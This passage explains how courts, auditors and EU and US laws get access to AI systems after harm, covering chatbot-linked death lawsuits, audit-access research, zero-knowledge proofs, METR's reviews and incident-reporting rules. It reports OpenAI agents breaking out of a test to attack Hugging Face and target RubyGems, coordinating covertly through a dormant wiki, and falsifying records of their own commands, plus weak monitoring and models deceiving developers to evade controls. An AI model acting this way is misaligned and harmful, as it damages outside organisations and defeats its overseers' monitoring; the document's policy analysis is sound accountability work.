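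OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its defence. In November 2025 it argued that the family had quoted them selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. A court needs the full record because both sides can find helpful passages in one this long.

A victim who never used the chatbot is in a much weaker position. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. He had publicly posted videos of some of the conversations, but the estate said OpenAI had refused to provide the rest. Further suits in 2026 included one against OpenAI in January by Stephanie Gray, over her son's suicide, and one against Google in March by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who had used Google's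 Gemini chatbot.

A complete chat log shows what the chatbot wrote, but not what the company knew about the danger or why it chose its safeguards. Families need test results, internal messages and the instructions in force at the time to find that out. The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died. A log can't establish whether someone would have lived without the chatbot either, so courts will also have to consider medical history and other people's evidence.

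Families have less evidence when a case involves a recommendation system rather than a chatbot, because there is no saved conversation. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died in 2021 after attempting a dangerous challenge that her mother says TikTok had recommended to her. A court dismissed her mother's lawsuit before any discovery, ruling that US law protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. An appeals court revived the case in 2024. Her mother will probably need evidence of how TikTok's system chose videos for Nylah.

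Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A Florida judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the evidence.

### What companies can reasonably protect

Some of the companies' objections are reasonable. A competitor who obtained source code or model weights could copy years of expensive work, and firms that expected this might invest less. Details of a chatbot's safeguards could help an attacker get around them, and each extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. Disclosure can also help people cheat. If Michigan had published exactly which discrepancies MiDAS looked for, some fraudulent claimants would have learned how to avoid them.

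Privacy is different because the people at risk are usually outside the lawsuit. The users behind the 20 million ChatGPT conversations did not choose to share them with newspapers' lawyers, and removing names does not always hide users' identities. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI has itself used people's conversations for training. This makes the company less convincing when it defends users' privacy, but a leak would harm those users just as much.

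Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that disclosure can do real harm by enabling cheating and copying. But they argue that a company can also use these fears to hide careless or biased decisions, so it should not have the final say on what to disclose. They would first require disclosure of error rates for different groups of people, which reveal little to cheats or competitors. If those rates showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to justify it or disclose more.

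This is a sensible starting point, since publishing MiDAS's 93% error rate would not have helped anyone commit fraud. But somebody must first find out which decisions were wrong and whom they affected. CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, recorded race only for applicants it had matched to a criminal record, so nobody could use its data to compare how often it flagged applicants of different races.

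Protective orders deal with many of the remaining risks by letting an expert see evidence that competitors and the public cannot, but their conditions have to be workable. TrueAllele's developer offered to let Pickett's expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The expert would have been automatically liable for $1 million for a breach and would have needed $3 million of insurance. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

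### Trying out the three-part test

Cen and colleagues' proposed test requires the requested access to offer at least as much benefit relative to its risk as the minimum access needed for a claim. Applying the test to *Lokken* shows how it might work and where it needs to change.

The judge first asks whether the plaintiffs can already prove that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement, and whether they could prove it with everything UnitedHealth has. They probably can't yet but could with that evidence, so the test continues. A reasonable minimum for their claim would be the program's prediction, the date payment stopped and the doctor's notes for each of 2,000 patients, plus the targets UnitedHealth set its staff. The plaintiffs need the targets because doctors who decided independently would also often agree with an accurate prediction, so agreement alone wouldn't show that the program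 replaced their judgement.

As a made-up example, suppose it would cost the plaintiffs $2 million to assemble this information themselves, and there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost UnitedHealth $20 million. The expected loss from a leak is $200,000, so the benefit is 10 times the expected loss.

Now suppose the plaintiffs also request the source code. It would cost them another $1 million to recreate, and its disclosure carries a 5% chance of a $30 million loss, or $1.5 million. The ratio for the whole request is

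(2 + 1) / (0.2 + 1.5) ≈ 1.8

This is below 10, so the request fails and the plaintiffs get the patient records and targets without the code. That is close to what the Minnesota court did, although it is unclear how much patient-level information its order covers. UnitedHealth could still propose a substitute, such as having a neutral expert make the comparison.

The test's weakness is how it measures benefit. Cen and colleagues measure it by what a claimant would have to spend to recreate the access, because a judge cannot know in advance how much the evidence will help. But if the source code had cost $50 million to recreate instead of $1 million, the ratio would be about 31 and the same request would pass, even though the code would prove no more about who made the decisions. A judge should therefore exclude anything irrelevant to the claim before comparing costs.

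### The European approach

European law has recently limited companies' ability to rely on trade secrets. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-203/22) that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an account of how different personal details would have changed the result might. Such an account is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information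 to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically give the trade secret priority.

The ruling's great strength is that somebody other than the company decides whether the information should stay secret. Its serious limitation for review after a death is that the GDPR does not protect dead people's data, although individual countries may make their own rules. If the council were in the EU, the woman might have been able to demand an explanation while she was alive, but her brother might have no such right. The council could also argue that the decision was not automated because a caseworker had approved it.

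The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help bereaved families more. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person seeking compensation for death, injury or certain other damage must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

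The directive also makes some claims easier to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- The court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
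- If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, for example, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Having to show only that something is likely will help claimants a lot in countries whose courts normally demand near certainty, but only a little where "more likely than not" is already the rule. If replay evidence indicates an 80% chance that an old assessment caused the 14-hour recommendation, that might be enough to show a likely link between the two. The brother would still have to connect the recommendation to his sister's death and persuade the court that advice about care hours can make software defective.

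The council's supplier could still say that it had deleted the spring model as a matter of routine and had nothing to hand over. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by treating a product without legally required logging as breaking safety rules. That would help the brother only if the law had required the software to keep logs.

He would also need a separate claim against the council, which used the software but did not make it. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with claims based on fault, including some against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Without it, a claim against the council would depend on national rules of evidence, which in much of Europe give claimants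 far less access to an opponent's files than American discovery does.

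## How can outsiders examine a system without making its secrets public?

A company can release information to everyone, or only to a reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential and faces a penalty for breaking that promise. Competitors and people trying to cheat the system can exploit published information, but they can exploit what a reviewer sees only if the reviewer leaks it. Many fair objections to publishing information therefore apply much less strongly to confidential review.

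Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure ideal, but they suggest deciding for each kind of information who should see it, when and on what legal grounds. For the council's care software, those decisions might look like this.

| Reader | What they might see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The software's purpose, the sources of its training data and its error rates for different groups | Very little |
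| The brother | His sister's file, the recommendation and what would have changed it | Exposing other people named in the file |
| A reviewer bound to secrecy | The model, its instructions, the logs and a sample of other residents' files | A leak |
| A judge alone | Anything whose secrecy the two sides dispute | The judge may misunderstand it, and the brother cannot respond |

Cofone and Strandburg would also allow a company less secrecy if its system works badly. A system that is usually wrong has little worth copying, and people who get around it may only be correcting its mistakes. A very accurate system is usually hard to cheat, so the difficult cases are the mediocre ones. This argument is persuasive, but someone has to measure the system's accuracy before anyone decides what to publish. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could do that.

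### How much access does a reviewer need?

Reviewers who can only put questions to a model have to think of the right ones. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that such reviewers cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Reviewers with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail. They can also train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is still there.

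Casper and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. The reviewer can only collect examples by asking it questions. If the model's internal activity contained no trace of whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that it did not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

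Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It keeps proprietary code private and costs relatively little. An auditor can use the same test on different systems, even after retraining, and can try situations that have not happened yet. Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access to give by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the software treats two groups equally, sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, and can then work out what evidence would justify rejecting the presumption.

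The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or some of what a victim needs for a legal claim. These are among the main things a review after harm has to establish. Their case for black-box access is strongest for routine audits of many companies, where nobody can tailor the method to each system. A reviewer can be thorough after a death, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument there. Replay still needs only inputs and outputs, provided that the inputs go to the original version of the system.

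Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much auditors benefit from greater access to a model. They trained "probes", small neural networks that do an auditor's job, and varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many questions it could use and how large it was. For the last two tasks below, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

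| Auditor's task | Models tested | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small models | With larger probes, more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small models | With yes-or-no answers alone, the probe scored about 0.50. The number behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and the inner layers about 0.11 more |
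| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no inner layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one inner layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 and one layer |

To find out whether the council's software gives people with multiple sclerosis too little, a reviewer should ask for more test cases, because differences between groups are measured from a model's outputs. After a death, the supplier has an obvious reason to fake those outputs, so the reviewer should also ask to see inside the model to check that the answers are honest. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but faking several layers of matching internal activity is harder.

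The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were missing from their training, and more access sometimes made it worse. A serious incident may well involve a fault that nobody has collected examples of, so a reviewer with full access could still miss it. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to what a real investigation needs. But the difference between the tasks makes sense and probably holds more widely.

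### Rooms, interfaces, sandboxes and court experts

The most flexible arrangement is a secure room at the company, where reviewers use its computers and cannot take copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The weights stay in the building, but the company controls the machines and how long reviewers can use them. OpenAI's outside investigators had six days on its premises and seven agreed questions, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

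Anthropic has since tried longer stays. In October 2026, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Reviewers who stay for months can learn where the useful evidence is, but they may also start to think like the company's staff.

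A research interface lets reviewers send tests to the company's servers, which run them on the real model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if reviewers can run any internal test without copying the weights. In one version, reviewers first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data that they can fully access. Results from the real model can still leak secrets, since some combinations of weights and internal activity would let a reviewer reconstruct the weights. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else needs to rule on the objections. Reviewers also have to trust that the company has connected the right model.

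A data sandbox mainly protects the people in the records. The data stays on a controlled machine, reviewers run their analyses there, and only approved results leave. Cofone and Strandburg describe similar "walled gardens", which might admit only qualified researchers and limit them to certain tests. But harmless-looking results can still expose someone. Suppose a reviewer learns that 41 residents receive an average of 20 hours of care a week, and that the average without one particular woman is 20.15. The totals are 820 and 806 hours, so she receives 14. The operator can block such comparisons or add random noise to the results, but this may also hide a harm that affects only a few people. Reviewers can also lose work they have done in a sandbox, as happened to lawyers for the newspapers suing OpenAI.

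A court can also appoint its own expert to examine the secret material and report to the judge. US federal judges have this power, and in most civil cases they can make the two sides share the fee. The company avoids showing its system to someone its opponent has hired, and the judge gets help understanding it. But everyone then depends on one person's competence. Cofone and Strandburg point out that judging such systems may take expertise in both data science and the subject of the decision, which in the council's case means machine learning and the care of people with multiple sclerosis. If the expert's report is secret, the brother cannot correct its mistakes, so his own expert should at least be able to read it and question its author.

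### Proving which model gave the answer

Outsiders can use cryptography to check which model is behind an interface. A commitment is a published number that fixes a secret without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the secret is true without revealing anything else about it. A toy version of the council's software can show how the two work together.

Suppose the model is a formula with two secret weights:

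hours = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is the number of daily tasks the woman cannot do alone, and x₂ is the number of times she fell in the past year. Her file lists 2 such tasks and 3 falls. The weights are 4 and 2, so the software recommends 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14 hours.

Before anyone uses the model, the supplier picks a secret random number for each weight, in this case 3 and 5. It then publishes two commitments, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 47:

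C₁ = 2⁴ × 3³ → 9

C₂ = 2² × 3⁵ → 32

The powers of 2 contain the weights, and the powers of 3 contain the random numbers that disguise them. After the woman's death, her brother's expert asks for proof that the committed model recommends 14 hours for her file. The supplier combines its random numbers in the same way as the weights, 3 × 2 + 5 × 3, and reveals the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 21. The expert then checks that

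C₁² × C₂³ = 2¹⁴ × 3²¹

Both sides leave a remainder of 24, so the proof succeeds. If the supplier had claimed that the model recommended 32 hours, the right-hand side would have been 36 and the check would have failed. The expert still does not know the weights, because weights of 1 and 4 would also give 14 hours and fit everything the supplier has revealed. With numbers this small, the supplier could support a false claim by trying different values in place of 21. Real systems use numbers so large that this search is impractical.

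A language model has billions of weights in many layers, and each layer works on the secret results of the one before, so proving every step takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That would cost about 50 cents on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. The same calculation without a proof takes less than a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours of chip time, or roughly $40, and a 40-page medical file would add to that. Newer methods have probably reduced these costs. A company could already afford such a proof for one disputed output after a death, but hardly for every answer its model gives.

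The proof shows that the committed model gives 14 hours for this file, but it does not establish which model was running on the day, because another model might also give 14. A long, distinctive piece of text would be better evidence than a single number. The proof also cannot show whether the file was accurate or whether 14 hours was defensible. The council's supplier could not have produced such a proof, because it had deleted the model.

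*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, extended the idea to training. The developer also commits to its training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. The scheme worked for simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models.

If both sides trust the same reviewer, letting that person examine the system in a secure room is usually simpler than using zero-knowledge proofs. The reviewer can compare the saved weights with a fingerprint recorded at the time of the decision, then run the model again. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when a company will not let anyone in or when the two sides cannot agree on a reviewer.

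### What a reviewer learned in confidence

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It concluded that the risk was low as of July. Anthropic published one version and gave METR a fuller internal one, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

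Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to tell.

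Readers still have to trust METR about those examples. The review was also fairly limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and could not check it against the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's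 mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully assess this disagreement without the redacted evidence.

Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She writes that outsiders may have to trust that a reviewer is not lying, but they should be able to form their own view of difficult judgements. Publishing the evidence also lets them tell a good reviewer from one who is too friendly to the company. She accepts that secrecy and limited time make complete openness impossible, and that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack left out its prompts and code. Her argument is strong, but it applies less well when the evidence is a dead woman's medical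 file. In that case, a second reviewer, also bound to secrecy, could check the first one's work.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who work independently of any contract with it. Both can be formally independent, but a company can drop an external auditor whose findings it dislikes. A reviewer that depends on the company's invitations, as METR did at OpenAI, also has a reason to be polite, even if it isn't paid.

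This pressure does not always lead to a favorable review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a company that expected such a finding could choose a different reviewer next time.

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there in which the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These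 auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Rechecking a chimney is also much easier than rechecking an investigation of a language model. Even so, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could choose the reviewer for each case. The brother could then get a review without paying for it, and the council's supplier could not choose the reviewer.

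Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing from financial auditing, where auditors in the United States follow common standards and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary has interests of its own. They think government agencies are best suited to reviewing private companies, and that unions or charities acting for affected people should perhaps owe those people a legal duty of loyalty. But the council is itself a public body, and a reviewer who answered to the officials who bought the software would have a reason to blame the caseworker.

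## What do laws require companies to record and report?

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies gave it access. A law can instead require a company to keep records and to tell a regulator when its system has seriously harmed someone. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind, but as of December 2026, most of those that would help the brother do not yet apply.

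### One death under the AI Act

Suppose the council is in an EU country, its supplier starts selling the care software in January 2028, and the woman dies that April. The software would be "high-risk", the Act's category for permitted uses that carry the strictest duties. Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services. The Act would apply wherever the supplier was based, because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market.

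Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The supplier might argue that the caseworker, not the software, cut the woman's hours. The word "indirectly" makes this a weak defence, but the Act doesn't specify how remote a cause can be. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

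Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the council to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. That would give the brother far more time than he would have if a provider deleted everything after 30 days.

The Act specifies what these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For care software, the supplier would decide which events were relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. A log with only times, version numbers and recommended hours might comply.

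Article 18 also requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. But the Act does not explicitly require the provider to keep the weights of old versions. A provider could therefore keep every required document and still delete the weights needed for replay.

The reporting rules, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces in full, would give the case roughly this timetable.

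| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | The software recommends 14 hours and the caseworker approves | The system logs relevant events |
| 24 April | The woman dies | Nothing yet, because nobody has connected her death with the software |
| 2 May | The brother complains, and the council concludes that the software may have contributed | The council immediately informs the supplier, then the authority |
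| 3 May | The supplier reads the message and suspects a link | The supplier reports to the authority immediately |
| 13 May | The ten-day limit for deaths expires | The supplier must have reported, even if its first report is incomplete |
| 20 May | Seven days have passed since a report on 13 May | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| 3 October | The logs are six months old | The supplier and the council may delete them |

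If the woman had survived with a serious injury, the limit would be 15 days. The supplier would have to report immediately only once it had established a link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and a suspicion would not be enough. For disrupted infrastructure and widespread breaches of EU law, the limit is two days. The time limit in Article 73 runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the deadline in the council's case might be 12 May.

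After reporting, the supplier must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable but narrow, because it requires the supplier only to inform the authorities, not to get their permission, and it covers only changes made as part of an investigation. A supplier that replaced the spring model in a routine update could argue that it had not broken the rule.

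Under Article 74, the authority can demand full access to the documentation and to the data the supplier used for training and testing. To get source code, it must show that it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's design requirements, and that it has exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. Requiring it to try documents first is reasonable, since they often reveal more than code. However, the authority would be checking whether the software complied with the Act, not whether it contributed to the woman's death.

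Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for data it strictly needs. The Act gives the brother no right to see the supplier's report or the authority's file. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can request documents from the authority under Article 77. The brother might therefore do better to persuade one of those bodies to look into the case than to ask for the file himself.

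Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman could have used it when her hours fell. But the right belongs to the person subject to the decision, and the Act doesn't mention relatives of someone who has died. The explanation would also have to come from the council, which might not know why the software recommended 14 hours.

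### What applies in December 2026

In 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Accounts differ on the adoption date, probably because Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, decided on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

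| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Incident reporting, authorities' access and explanations for high-risk systems (Articles 73, 74 and 86) | Since 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Classification, logging and retention for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
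| The same rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |

The new regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except for one provision about guidelines. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, is postponed. The regulation does not explain how Article 73 applies in the meantime. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 yet, because no system is legally high-risk. A regulator could argue that Annex III already shows which systems the Act treats as high-risk, but it would struggle to fine a company on that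 basis.

Articles 74 and 86 also depend on a system being high-risk. If the woman died in an EU country today, the council's supplier would probably have no duty under the AI Act to log the system's recommendation or to report or investigate her death. Other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply.

The delay could last longer for software already in use. A high-risk system on the market before the new rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling more units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private insurer's system has no such deadline. The council's supplier replaced its model twice, which might count as a significant change and end the exemption early. The exemption therefore gives suppliers a reason not to change an old design,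 even one that needs improvement.

Cars are largely outside these rules because they have their own safety legislation. The 2026 regulation made a similar change for machinery, which includes many industrial robots. The Commission must now add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 73 and other provisions, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Companies also lack final instructions on what to report. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), offered a draft and a reporting form on 26 September, almost two months late, and asked for comments by 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission listed the guidance as still in preparation when it proposed postponing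 the high-risk rules, and it does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

The draft is still the best indication of how the Commission interprets the law. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction could include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. Freshfields reports that a provider who doesn't know where an incident happened should use the deployer's business address to find the right national authority. The draft's factors for judging environmental harm are how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

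### Reports about the most capable models

The Act places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay".

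The Act doesn't define undue delay, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 does. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, and the company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

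Incident reports under the Code should include some of what a reviewer would want, such as the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and a root cause analysis. That analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

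OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were the system's first serious test. The company told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had also spent two months passing messages to one another through about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported this incident but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

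Euractiv's article is mainly about another incident. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

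It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report these events. The wiki incident caused no proven damage, and TNW notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without measurable harm. The Act also excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how the law applies when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

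It would be odd if a company had to report a released model that hacked someone but not a more dangerous one that escaped before release, because whether the model had been released would make no difference to the person whose systems it damaged.

The Commission has followed up on what it received. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how their safety practices had changed. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a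 provider for incomplete answers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of "frontier" models. These are models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The two laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as does Illinois's SB 315. The definition covers:

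- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

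These laws would almost certainly not help the brother. One wrong recommendation about care hours isn't a catastrophe or a loss of control, even if the software runs on a frontier model.

The laws may not cover the Hugging Face attack either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) found that only the part of the definition about deception could apply. The agents had broken out of their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

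METR's later finding that agents had sometimes falsified the record of their own commands makes it easier to argue that there was deception. But discovering this took an investigation, and the legal duty to report is supposed to arise before one. Arnold and Llerena consider this a basic flaw. Claimants face the same Catch-22 in court, except that here the company decides whether the threshold has been met.

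The two states differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

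Neither California nor New York will routinely publish individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will issue an anonymised annual summary from 2027. New York's new office will also report annually. In a year with only one or two incidents, an anonymised summary will have to leave out almost everything useful to avoid identifying the company.

The reports contain little information. California requires companies to report the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask for more, such as how the company detected the incident, what instructions the agents had and whether there had been earlier warnings. The last question was important in the Hugging Face incident because a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June.

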